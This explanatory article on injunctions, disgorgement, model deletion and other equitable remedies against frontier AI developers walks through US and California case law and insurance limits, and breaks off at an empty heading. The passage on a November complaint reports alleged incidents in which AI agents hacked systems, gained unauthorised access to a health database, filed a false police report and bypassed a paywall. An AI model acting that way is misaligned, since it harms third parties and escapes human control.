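# Injunctions, disgorgement and other equitable remedies against AI developers

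## What equitable remedies are and why damages may fall short for AI

An equitable remedy is a court order, other than one for damages, that a judge grants at their own discretion and usually without a jury. Damages are money that a defendant pays to make up for a loss it caused. A court can use equitable remedies to make a company stop selling a product, change how it makes one, hand over its profits, destroy something it built or return assets to a charitable purpose. Lawyers in environmental, securities, privacy and charity cases have relied on such orders for decades. By late 2026, plaintiffs in the United States were asking judges to use them against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of the harm they complained of was small for each person but affected millions, and some had not yet happened.

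### Law and equity

The split between damages and equitable relief began in England. For centuries the common-law courts there mostly awarded money, under rigid forms of action and with a jury. People who could not get a fair result under those rules petitioned the king's Lord Chancellor, whose court grew into a separate system, called equity, that could order a person to do something or to stop doing it. The framers of the US Constitution gave the federal courts both kinds of case, and the discretion this gave judges caused periodic argument, according to *Jurisdiction*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. In 1938 the Supreme Court merged the procedures for both into a single "civil action", as the Center's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure Merge Equity and Common Law* describes. Courts still use the old distinction to decide who has a constitutional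 right to a jury, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Right to a Jury Trial in Civil Cases Part 3* explains.

Many lawyers regard the rest of the distinction between legal and equitable remedies as outdated. Bray, in *The System of Equitable Remedies*, argues that it is still useful. In Bray's account, equitable remedies, the tools for managing them and the limits on their use form a system that is good at compelling action or inaction, especially where the conduct continues over time and is hard to measure. Bray writes about American law in general, but the description fits AI development fairly well, because developers continually train, adjust and re-release their models, and it is hard to put a dollar figure on a missing safety test.

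### The main orders

An injunction is a court order to stop doing something (a prohibitory injunction) or to do something (a mandatory injunction). For example, a judge might forbid a factory to discharge solvent into a river, or make it install a filter. A preliminary injunction lasts only until the court decides the case. Abatement is a similar remedy for public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. It requires the defendant to end the nuisance or pay for the work that ends it, as when a court makes the owner of a leaking waste site pay to clean the groundwater.

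Disgorgement and restitution both take money from the defendant, and people often confuse them. Disgorgement takes the profit the defendant made from the wrong, regardless of how much the victims lost. A trader who made $2 million on inside information gives up $2 million, even if nobody can identify who lost money. Restitution returns money or property to the person it came from, so a company that hid a $10 fee in its subscriptions refunds $10 to each subscriber.

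Two specialised remedies also matter for AI. Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is an order to destroy a trained model, such as a face-recognition system that a company trained on photographs it had no right to use. Under charitable trust law, a court can require a charity to use its assets for the charitable purpose for which donors gave them, so it could stop a hospital charity from giving its building to its directors.

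A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. For example, a polluter and a regulator might agree on a timetable for cutting emissions, which the judge then signs. Contempt is disobedience of a court order. A company that ignores an injunction might pay a fine for each day it fails to comply, and an individual who does so can, in rare cases, go to jail.

### What changes in practice

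A plaintiff who proves a breach of contract and a loss has a right to damages, but an injunction is at the judge's discretion. Even when the plaintiff proves that the defendant broke the law, the judge may refuse an injunction because it would place too great a burden on the defendant or the public. The judge, usually sitting without a jury, finds the facts and gives reasons for the decision. In AI cases, this may involve hearing experts disagree about what a model did in testing.

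The plaintiff's own behaviour also counts. Under the defence of laches, a plaintiff's delay can defeat a claim if the defendant came to rely on the plaintiff's silence. Someone who waits two years after a model's release, while thousands of businesses build products on it, will struggle to get an order withdrawing it. Under the defence of unclean hands, a court can refuse to help a plaintiff whose own misconduct bears on the dispute. A developer that skips safety tests would be badly placed to ask a court to stop a competitor's launch for skipping them too.

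Judges keep control of an injunction after they grant it. Courts can enforce it through contempt and can modify or dissolve it when circumstances change, according to a Jotwell review of Bray's article (Jotwell is a site where legal academics discuss one another's work). Courts have no equivalent control over damages, since the case normally ends with the payment. The power to revise an order is important for software, because an injunction that names a particular model in January may be out of date by summer.

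The largest difference is that a court can grant an injunction before anyone has suffered a loss, whereas it awards damages afterward. How certain the harm must be is a hard question, and much of the argument over AI depends on the answer.

### Why damages may not restrain a developer

The case for relying on damages assumes that somebody will sue, that there will be a loss to sue over and that the company will be able to pay. For AI, each of these assumptions can fail. When they hold, the case is a serious one. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and can choose the cheapest way to do so without a judge telling it how to build software. The developer also knows its own systems better than any court will.

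If AI makes a fraud easy and the fraud takes $5 from each of 40 million people, the total loss is $200 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $5. Class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, exist to address this kind of diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly that few people have reason to sue. They sometimes work against AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action, and in 2025 Semafor reported that a judge had given preliminary approval. But those plaintiffs could identify specific books and their owners. Consumers of an AI product have often accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions, and people who never used the product may not be able to show that it caused their loss.

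Some harms are spread across society. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that erode trust and destabilise the geopolitical order (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If that happened, almost everyone would be worse off, but hardly anyone would have standing, the personal stake in a dispute that a plaintiff needs for a court to hear the case.

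Incidents in 2026 exposed a related gap in what damages cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed against five frontier developers in California in November, alleges that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions) acted without human control. Citing press reports, it says that agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. If all of this is true, damages for bypassing the paywall might be the price of a subscription, and damages for the false report might cover some hours of detectives' time. The plaintiffs care about these events mainly as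 signs that developers cannot control their systems, and an award that compensates the direct victims would include almost nothing for that.

Damages are even less suited to harm that has not happened yet. A person who has been exposed to a risk but not injured usually has no claim for money. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying there is about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If that figure is anywhere near right, the expected loss is enormous, but a court cannot award damages for it until the harm occurs, and if the harm is human extinction, nobody would be left to collect them.

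For ordinary accidents, the threat of damages encourages companies to prevent harm before it happens. A car maker doesn't need to lose a lawsuit over each defect before it starts testing brakes. But this deterrent depends on the company being able to pay for the harm it might cause.

### Harm larger than the company could pay

A defendant is judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay what a court awards against it. This weakens a company's incentive to prevent large disasters, because it can lose no more than it has, however great the harm. Suppose a disaster would cause harm *H*, the victims could collect at most *A* from the company, and some precaution would lower the probability of the disaster by *d*. The precaution is worth *d* × *H* to society, but if *H* is greater than *A*, it saves the company only *d* × *A* in expected damages.

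Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October accounts as showing about $131 billion on hand. If a precaution cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%, society would gain $10 billion in expected terms, but Anthropic, counting only the cash it could lose, would save about $1.31 billion. A precaution costing $3 billion would be well worth taking for society, but the threat of damages alone would not lead Anthropic to take it.

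The calculation is crude. Shareholders would also lose the business itself, so they have more at stake, and managers may care about catastrophe for reasons other than liability. On the other hand, victims would have to share the assets with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and some of the suppliers would presumably have claims if the company failed.

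The $1.5 billion copyright settlement is a little over 1% of that $131 billion. Anthropic can therefore pay settlements of the size AI companies have reached so far, and damages can deter it in the normal way. A much smaller claim could exceed what a small developer can pay.

Insurance could in principle close the gap. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to charge careless companies more and to insist on precautions. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance, where one homeowner has little reason to think about the neighbours' houses, but a company that insures the whole street gains from making each house harder to burn. This can work for AI only if insurers are willing to sell the cover.

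Anthropic has warned investors that a disastrous incident involving AI could do more harm than any one insurer, and perhaps even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", would be able to cover. Nolan reported the warning from the 26 October 2026 version of Anthropic's S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The warning also appears on page 53 of Amendment No. 2, dated 10 November 2026, which the nonprofits cite and summarise as meaning that the whole insurance industry combined may be unable to underwrite the risk.

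Companies draft risk warnings like this one broadly, because investors can sue over a danger that a prospectus left out, and Anthropic did not estimate how large or how likely such an incident would be. Still, the company told prospective investors that its cover could run out.

There is similar evidence involving much smaller sums. Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times. Setting money aside helps a company pay ordinary claims but does not reduce the judgment-proof problem, because that money was already available to victims.

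Insurers are also removing AI cover from ordinary business policies. State commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate cover, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper that takes the figure from the news site The Information. The retreat may not last. Semafor compares it with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers lost heavily, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and learned to price the risk. Repeated cyberattacks gave them the data to do that, but they would have very little data for pricing an unprecedented catastrophe.

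Equitable remedies avoid some of these difficulties and share others. A court measures disgorgement by the defendant's gain, so nobody has to add up the losses of 40 million people. But disgorgement can't exceed that gain, which may be tiny compared with the harm. An order to pay for abatement, like an award of damages, is limited by what the defendant can pay. An injunction to halt a training run differs because the cost of obeying it does not grow with the size of the disaster it prevents.

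Courts of equity traditionally acted only where damages would be inadequate, so every weakness of damages is also an argument for an injunction. Anthropic's warning about insurance helps a plaintiff show that damages would be inadequate, but not that the catastrophe is likely, which will probably be harder.

The table gives the usual position for each order. Particular statutes change both who may ask and what they must prove.

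| Order | Who can seek it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injunction | A person or organisation with standing, or a public body acting under a statute | Usually a threat of irreparable harm (harm that money paid later would not put right) |
| Abatement | Public authorities, and private people whom the nuisance injures in a special way | A nuisance for which the defendant is responsible |
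| Disgorgement | Mostly regulators, and private plaintiffs in some cases, such as breach of trust | A wrong, and a profit that came from it |
| Restitution | The person who lost the money or property, or a public body on their behalf | A transfer that the defendant has no right to keep |
| Model deletion | So far mainly the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator | A model that the company built on unlawful conduct, such as misuse of personal data |
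| Charitable trust enforcement | Normally the state attorney general | Assets committed to a charitable purpose, and a departure from it |
| Consent decree | The parties to the case, jointly | Their agreement and a judge's approval |
| Contempt sanctions | The party that the order protects, or the court itself | A clear order that the defendant knew about and disobeyed |

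## The tests a plaintiff must pass to get an injunction

Over the past twenty years, the US Supreme Court has made injunctions harder to get in federal court. A plaintiff must have standing, face irreparable harm and persuade the judge that the order would do more good than damage. California's courts apply a looser test, which matters because the nonprofits' suit against five frontier developers is in those courts.

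### After the plaintiff has won

A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case, once the plaintiff has proved that the defendant broke the law. The modern federal test comes from a patent dispute, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on a way of running an online marketplace, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The Supreme Court's opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full, lists four things that even a winning plaintiff must show:

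1. The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Damages and similar remedies cannot adequately make up for it.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Irreparable injury and inadequate damages are nearly the same requirement. Gergen, Golden and Smith argued in *The Supreme Court's Accidental Revolution?* (2012) that courts of equity had never used a four-part test like this, although the Supreme Court presented it as traditional. Lower courts have nevertheless applied the test well beyond patent cases.

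The trial judge had refused MercExchange an injunction, largely because the company was willing to license its patent and did not use the invention itself. The appeals court reversed, applying its general rule that a patent owner who wins gets an injunction except in unusual cases. The Supreme Court held that neither court had properly weighed the four factors, and sent the case back for a judge to weigh them on the facts.

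Justice Kennedy, joined by three other justices, also warned that some firms hold patents only to collect fees, and that the threat of an injunction lets them charge far more than the invention is worth. He thought damages might be enough when the invention is a small part of a large product. AI developers will probably repeat this argument. If a company trained a model on a billion documents and had no right to use ten thousand of them, an order to withdraw the whole model would give the owners of those documents enormous bargaining power. The argument is weaker against a plaintiff who says the model as a whole is dangerous, because a court then has no small part to value separately.

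### Before the trial

A lawsuit can take years, and developers replace their models every few months. A plaintiff who wants to stop a particular release or training run therefore needs a preliminary injunction. The leading federal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because it could injure whales and dolphins. According to Justia's summary of the case, the judge must decide whether the plaintiff is likely to win the case, whether the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, whether the balance of hardships favours the plaintiff, and whether an injunction is in the public interest.

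The main dispute was over the word "likely." The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that too lenient, though it did not say what probability would be enough.

The groups lost mainly on the public interest. The trial judge had ordered the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, compared with the 200 yards the Navy had accepted, and to cut its power by 75% in certain water conditions. Senior officers testified that this would ruin realistic training against submarines. The appeals court dismissed their concerns as speculative because the Navy had never trained under such rules. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the same is almost always true when a plaintiff asks a court to change a defendant's conduct, and he deferred to the officers. The Court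 thus accepted more uncertainty about how the order would affect the Navy than about the harm the groups alleged. A developer that supplies the military would probably look for similar testimony. Judges would owe its executives less deference than they gave the officers, but defence officials could testify for it.

*Winter* also limits how far an order can go beyond the legal wrong. The groups' underlying complaint was that the Navy had not prepared an environmental impact statement, a detailed study that federal agencies must write before major projects. The Court observed that a judge could order the Navy to write the study without stopping the training. By the same reasoning, if a developer unlawfully failed to publish a safety assessment, a court would more likely order it to publish the assessment than to stop training its models.

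One passage helps plaintiffs. The Court thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, so the training was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". Frontier AI training is much closer to that description. But the Court made the remark in passing, about a statute meant to produce information, and developers would answer that they test their models, so the effects are not completely unknown.

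Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, noted that the Navy's own assessment predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and nearly 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. She also defended the "sliding scale", under which a very strong showing on one factor makes up for a weaker showing on another, and did not believe the majority had abolished it. The appeals courts have since disagreed about whether it survives. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California's federal courts, still allows an injunction where the plaintiff raises "serious questions" about the law and the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favour, provided that irreparable harm is likely and the order serves the public interest. The Fourth Circuit requires that the plaintiff be likely to win.

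Federal rules also require a plaintiff to post security, which covers losses if the court turns out to have restrained the defendant wrongly. Judges can set a nominal sum, and often do in public-interest cases, but security covering the full cost of pausing a frontier training run could be more than a nonprofit can afford. Federal agencies do not have to post security.

### How statutes and public agencies change the test

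Congress can take the weighing away from judges, as it did in the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, learned this while building the Tellico Dam. A biologist had found a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the part of the river that the reservoir would flood, and the fish seemed to live nowhere else. The trial judge found that the dam would probably wipe out the fish but refused to stop the project, which was about 80% complete. Stopping would have wasted some $53 million of the $78 million already spent.

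In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order halting the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish called the snail darter. The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise an endangered species, and no exception applied. Chief Justice Burger wrote that judges had neither the expertise nor a mandate from voters to weigh the fish against the dam, and that Congress had already done so. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam from the Act, and the reservoir was filled.

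Four years after *Hill*, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) showed how rare such statutes are. Navy pilots training at Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico, sometimes dropped bombs in the sea. The federal water pollution statute treated munitions as a pollutant, and the Navy had no permit to discharge them. The trial judge found that the bombs had not harmed the water, ordered the Navy to apply for a permit and let the training continue in the meantime. The Supreme Court held that the judge could do this. It reasoned that the statute's purpose was clean water and that the permit was only a means to it. Fines and criminal penalties could also enforce the statute, whereas in *Hill* only an injunction could have saved the fish.

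Justice Stevens objected that the judge had in effect written the Navy a temporary permit, when Congress had left questions of harm to the Environmental Protection Agency and questions of national security to the President. The objection has some force for AI, where a legislature might require a licence because it does not trust judges to assess a model's dangers case by case. After *Romero-Barcelo*, a licensing statute would not guarantee that a court stopped an unlicensed training run. To guarantee that, the drafters would have to write a flat ban or say that the court must halt the run. The water statute contained a stricter rule for emergencies, directing the agency to seek an immediate stop to pollution that posed "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to people's health.

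For a long time, federal agencies could get preliminary relief more easily than private plaintiffs. The National Labor Relations Board, which polices unfair treatment of workers, can ask a court for a temporary order while its own slow proceedings continue. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, five appeals courts used a two-part test to decide whether to grant such orders, four used the *Winter* factors and two combined the approaches. The two-part test required the Board to show "reasonable cause" to believe that an employer had broken the law and that relief would be "just and proper". The appeals court whose ruling the Supreme Court reviewed found reasonable cause if the Board's legal theory was "substantial and not frivolous".

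In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the easier test for injunctions sought by the National Labor Relations Board. Starbucks had dismissed several union organisers who had let a television crew into their store after hours, and the Board had won an order reinstating them. Eight justices held that the Board must satisfy the ordinary four-factor test, because courts presume that Congress wants traditional equitable rules to apply unless it clearly says otherwise. Justice Thomas, as Mann recounts in *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute*, found it hard to imagine the Board ever losing under the old standard. Justice Jackson agreed that the four factors applied but thought judges should look less closely at the merits, since Congress had made the Board the main judge of labour disputes.

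The decision affects more than labour law. Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues (2024), in *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standards To Secure Section 10(j) Relief*, expect lower courts to examine more closely whether each agency's statute displaces the usual principles. Some statutes plainly alter them, by raising the burden or setting how much weight a factor receives. The Federal Trade Commission's statute requires courts to weigh the equities and consider the agency's chance of success. It does not mention irreparable harm, and courts have generally not made the agency prove it. An agency created to regulate AI would need similarly explicit wording in its statute to depart from the usual principles.

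### The error-cost formula

A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction does not yet know who is right and can make two kinds of mistake: refusing an order to a plaintiff who deserved it, or restraining a defendant who did nothing wrong. Leubsdorf, in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978), argued that judges should try to minimise the expected irreparable loss from both. Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into algebra in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (7th Cir. 1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. The judge should grant the injunction if

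*P* × *Hp* > (1 − *P*) × *Hd*

Here *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. *Hp* is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer before trial if the judge refuses the injunction, and *Hd* is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning the case and would suffer a harm of 100 without an injunction, while the injunction would cause the defendant a harm of 20. The expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30 if the judge refuses the injunction and 0.7 × 20 = 14 if the judge grants it. The judge should therefore grant it, even though the plaintiff will probably lose the case. The lowest acceptable chance of success is *Hd* / (*Hp* + *Hd*), where *Hp* is the harm to the plaintiff and *Hd* is the harm to the defendant. Here it is 20/120, or about 17%. If the harm to the defendant were 50, the threshold would rise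 to a third, and the plaintiff's 30% chance would be too low.

*P* measures the strength of the legal claim, not the probability of an AI disaster. That probability is part of *Hp*, so a low-probability catastrophe can still make *Hp* large. Courts have to deal with that problem separately, under the law on future harm.

Few courts put numbers into Posner's formula. He offered it as an aid to analysis, not as a replacement for the traditional test, and another panel of the same court said much the same within weeks. The Seventh Circuit kept a sliding scale, but in 2020 it acknowledged that a better than negligible chance of success was no longer enough. *Winter* is hard to reconcile with the example above, since most people would not call a 30% chance "likely".

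Judge Swygert dissented in *American Hospital Supply*, objecting that the formula made a decision that depends on judgment seem more precise than it is. Nobody can put a number on the loss of a whale population, and a judge who has to choose one after a few days of hurried evidence may only be justifying a conclusion already reached. The formula also has no separate term for the public interest, so a judge has to add harm to non-parties to *Hp* or *Hd*. That matters a great deal in AI cases, where nearly all the harm and much of the benefit would fall on non-parties. These are good reasons not to decide cases by calculation, but they do less to undermine the formula's basic insight that a weak claim about a very large harm can deserve more protection than a strong claim about a small one.

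### Who may ask in a federal court

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing before any of these tests apply. The Constitution limits federal judges to real disputes, so the plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. They must show standing separately for each remedy they want.

*City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) is the main obstacle to getting an order about future conduct. Police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and, by his account, choked him unconscious without provocation. Lyons could sue for damages, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could not seek an injunction against the chokeholds, because he could not show a real and immediate threat that the police would choke him again. Justice Marshall argued in dissent that nobody could ever show this in advance, so nobody could challenge the policy.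 Similarly, a patient whose records were exposed by an AI agent could seek damages, but to get an injunction they would need evidence that an agent was likely to expose their records again.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is somewhat more helpful. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had not sent the false alerts about 6,332 class members to any business in the period at issue. The Court held, again by five to four, that these people could not collect damages for a risk that never materialised. But it said that a person facing future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". A risk can therefore support an injunction even when it cannot support damages, which roughly fits the needs of a plaintiff worried about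 AI.

Plaintiffs will have difficulty proving that the risk is imminent and personal. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because their injury depended on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. Many accounts of AI catastrophe depend on even longer chains of guesses. The Court also held, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), that a campaign group cannot create standing by spending its own money to oppose what worries it.

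These limits push plaintiffs towards state courts, which the federal Constitution's standing rules do not bind. If a developer moves a case from state to federal court and the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the federal judge must normally send it back. State attorneys general are in an even better position, because legislatures authorise them to sue for breaches of state law without showing that they were personally harmed. But states have their own restrictions, such as California's rule that a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property.

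### Whom the order may protect

Even a plaintiff with standing may not be able to get an injunction that protects everyone else. Before *Trump v. CASA* (2025), several judges had blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Supreme Court held in that case, six to three, that federal judges probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions, because the English equity courts of 1789 did nothing comparable. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but generally may not go beyond that.

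The ruling would restrict some orders against AI developers far more than others. A court could order a developer to stop using one plaintiff's voice without protecting anyone else's, but an order halting a dangerous training run would protect everyone the run endangered. Justice Barrett's majority opinion gives the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at night. A court can protect the person who sued only by having the music turned down, and it may do so even though the rest of the street benefits. Orders about how a developer trains or secures a model would often benefit other people in the same way. The ruling also leaves class actions available. It does not control what state judges may do under state law, because its reasoning rests on a federal statute.

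### California's test

When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether refusing the order would harm the plaintiff more than granting it would harm the defendant. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that the more a plaintiff shows on one factor, the less they need to show on the other. However severe the harm, the plaintiff must have some possibility of winning. In *Butt*, a school district had run out of money and planned to close its schools six weeks early, and the court upheld a preliminary order making the state keep the children in school.

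California's test is close to the Leubsdorf-Posner formula without the numbers. The plaintiff in the worked example, with a 30% chance of winning and a great deal to lose, would have a reasonable chance of getting an injunction in a California court but a poor one in a federal court that applies *Winter* strictly. California judges still consider irreparable harm, but as part of comparing the harms.

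Public authorities also benefit from a presumption about harm. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a hazardous waste case, a government body enforcing a law that expressly allows injunctions must show that it will probably win. The court then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the presumption is rebutted and the judge compares the actual harms. In 2020, California's attorney general and three city attorneys won a preliminary injunction that barred Uber and Lyft from treating their drivers as independent contractors. The Court of Appeal upheld it, although both companies argued that it would upend their businesses. Voters exempted the companies from the underlying law a few weeks later. Private plaintiffs, including the nonprofits suing the AI developers, do not get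 the presumption, and unlike the state they normally have to post a bond.

Whether an injunction requires conduct (mandatory) or forbids it (prohibitory) also affects how soon it takes effect. In California, an appeal automatically suspends a mandatory injunction but leaves a prohibitory one in force unless a court suspends it. An order to build a new testing programme would therefore normally not take effect until the appeal ended, which could take longer than the model stays in use, while an order not to release the model would bind the developer at once. Developers have an incentive to argue that a ban is a command to change how they operate, and appeals courts look at what an order does, whatever its wording.

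## Injunctions against harm that has not yet happened

American judges often say that they will not grant an injunction against speculative harm, meaning harm that has not happened and whose probability the parties dispute. In *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator, Johnson (2009) argues that this overstates the law. Courts occasionally forbid conduct simply because it is too dangerous. In most injunction cases, the facts are fairly clear and the parties argue about the law. For example, if an airport stays open later, there will be more noise, and the question is whether the neighbours have a right to quiet. When a plaintiff fears an accident, the judge has to predict the facts, which is harder. Regulators and the police also deal with most dangers before anyone sues.

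Johnson's best example of a court stopping a danger is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (6th Cir. 1946). A coal company in the mountains of eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, and a railway company feared this would cause landslides on its branch line. The trial judge thought the ground would probably slip but that a slide was unlikely to hit a passing train, and refused an injunction. The appeals court reversed. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely, but said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". It can't have meant this literally, since a railway through mountains carries some risk to life even without mining. Later courts have examined the probability of harm much more closely.

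### Fibres in Lake Superior

Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and washed about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The federal government sued in 1972, and three states and several environmental groups joined it. The case was about ordinary water pollution until June 1973, when the plaintiffs argued that the waste contained fibres almost identical to a type of asbestos. Workers who breathe asbestos have higher rates of cancer, and about 200,000 people drank water from the lake.

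In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA*, Bright (1975) reviewed the evidence for the federal appeals court. The trial had lasted 139 days and heard more than 100 witnesses. Laboratories had found fibres in the air of Silver Bay and in Duluth's tap water, but nobody knew whether swallowing them was harmful. The trial court therefore commissioned a study comparing tissue from recently deceased Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years with tissue from people in Houston. The study found virtually no fibres from Reserve's plant. The plaintiffs' main medical witness had said beforehand that this result would persuade him there was no danger so far. Afterwards, the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small.

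The other evidence was also weak. Experiments on rats gave conflicting results, and cancer statistics for Duluth showed no increase that doctors could attribute to the plant. One of the plaintiffs' experts calculated that residents had swallowed an amount of fibre comparable to that of asbestos workers, but he assumed 25 million fibres per litre of water, twice the average that seven laboratories had measured in Duluth. Dr Brown, a court-appointed expert, could not predict that anyone would get cancer. As a physician, though, he thought that a substance known to cause cancer in humans should not be in the drinking water.

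In April 1974 the trial judge ordered the discharges to stop at once. This would have closed a plant that employed about 3,000 people and, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, produced 12% of the country's iron ore. The appeals court suspended the order and in March 1975 replaced it with a milder one. Bright wrote that harm was not more likely than not, but that the fibres raised "a reasonable medical concern", and that this was enough for an injunction on reasonable terms. Reserve had to start cutting its air emissions immediately, because the evidence about breathing fibres was stronger. It got a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land or close the plant.

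The plaintiffs in *Reserve Mining* could win with a probability of harm below 50% largely because of the wording of a statute. The federal water pollution law then in force covered discharges "endangering" people's health, and Bright read the word as including potential harm. He noted that most common-law nuisance cases require present harm or at least an immediate threat, and cited *Harris Stanley* as an exception. *Reserve Mining* is therefore a weaker precedent for suing an AI developer in nuisance than it first appears, though it would be a good one under a statute that prohibited endangering the public with AI.

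The extra time lasted about five years. In January 1976 the appeals court removed the trial judge for bias and for deliberately disregarding its ruling, according to ELR's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. That October it upheld a deadline of 7 July 1977 for ending the discharges (ELR's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976)). But the company and the state were still fighting over where to put the waste. A state trial court ordered permits for a site called Mile Post 7 in January 1977, and the state's agencies appealed (Minnesota Supreme Court, *Reserve Mining Co. v. Herbst* (1977)). Appeals continued until 1980, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*, and Reserve didn't stop dumping in the lake until that year. At 67,000 tons a day, five more years of dumping comes to about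 120 million tons. An AI developer given even six months to make a model safe might have replaced the model before the deadline.

### A landfill above a coal mine

In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc.* (1981), the plaintiffs had no such statute to rely on but won a much harsher order. SCA Services ran a landfill for toxic industrial waste, most of it inside the village of Wilsonville. Under state permits, it buried drums of cyanide, arsenic, pesticides and PCBs (toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment) in trenches about 15 feet deep, under a layer of clay. An abandoned coal mine lay about 300 feet below. The village sued in April 1977, soon after the site opened.

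An engineer testifying for the village had found the ground sinking on a farm about half a mile away. He dug a trench there, poured green dye into a crack ten feet from it and saw the dye come out in the trench within 25 minutes. He predicted that the ground under the landfill would sink too, letting water in and chemicals out. Tests by the company's own engineer showed that the soil's permeability was roughly ten times the state's suggested limit. A biochemist testified that the chemicals might mix and explode, although he could not write down a formula for the reaction.

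The company's experts disputed almost all of this, and a federal team reported that the monitoring wells had shown no contamination. But two of the wells were 650 feet apart, and the company tested the samples only for certain chemicals. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the site, dig up all the waste and restore the land. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1981 and refused a rehearing that October.

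The court agreed with SCA that the plaintiffs had to show a high probability of a serious injury, but held that they had done so. It would not defer to the state agency that had issued the permits, because the agency had relied on company data that were shown at trial to be wrong. The federal Environmental Protection Agency warned that digging up the drums could cause fires and release gas, and the court found it ironic that these were some of the dangers the village had complained of.

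Justice Ryan agreed with the result, but he would have let courts act on a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. This rule would greatly help plaintiffs suing AI developers, but the majority did not adopt it.

Two features of the case make it hard to apply to AI. First, the site was already a nuisance because of dust, smells and spills from trucks, so the court could say that only the worst of the damage lay in the future. Second, SCA meant to leave the waste there permanently, and a landfill with a 1% chance of leaking each year has a 63% chance of leaking at least once in a century. A plaintiff who wants to stop a particular AI model may have to show that it will do harm within a year or so.

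### A cement plant that could pay

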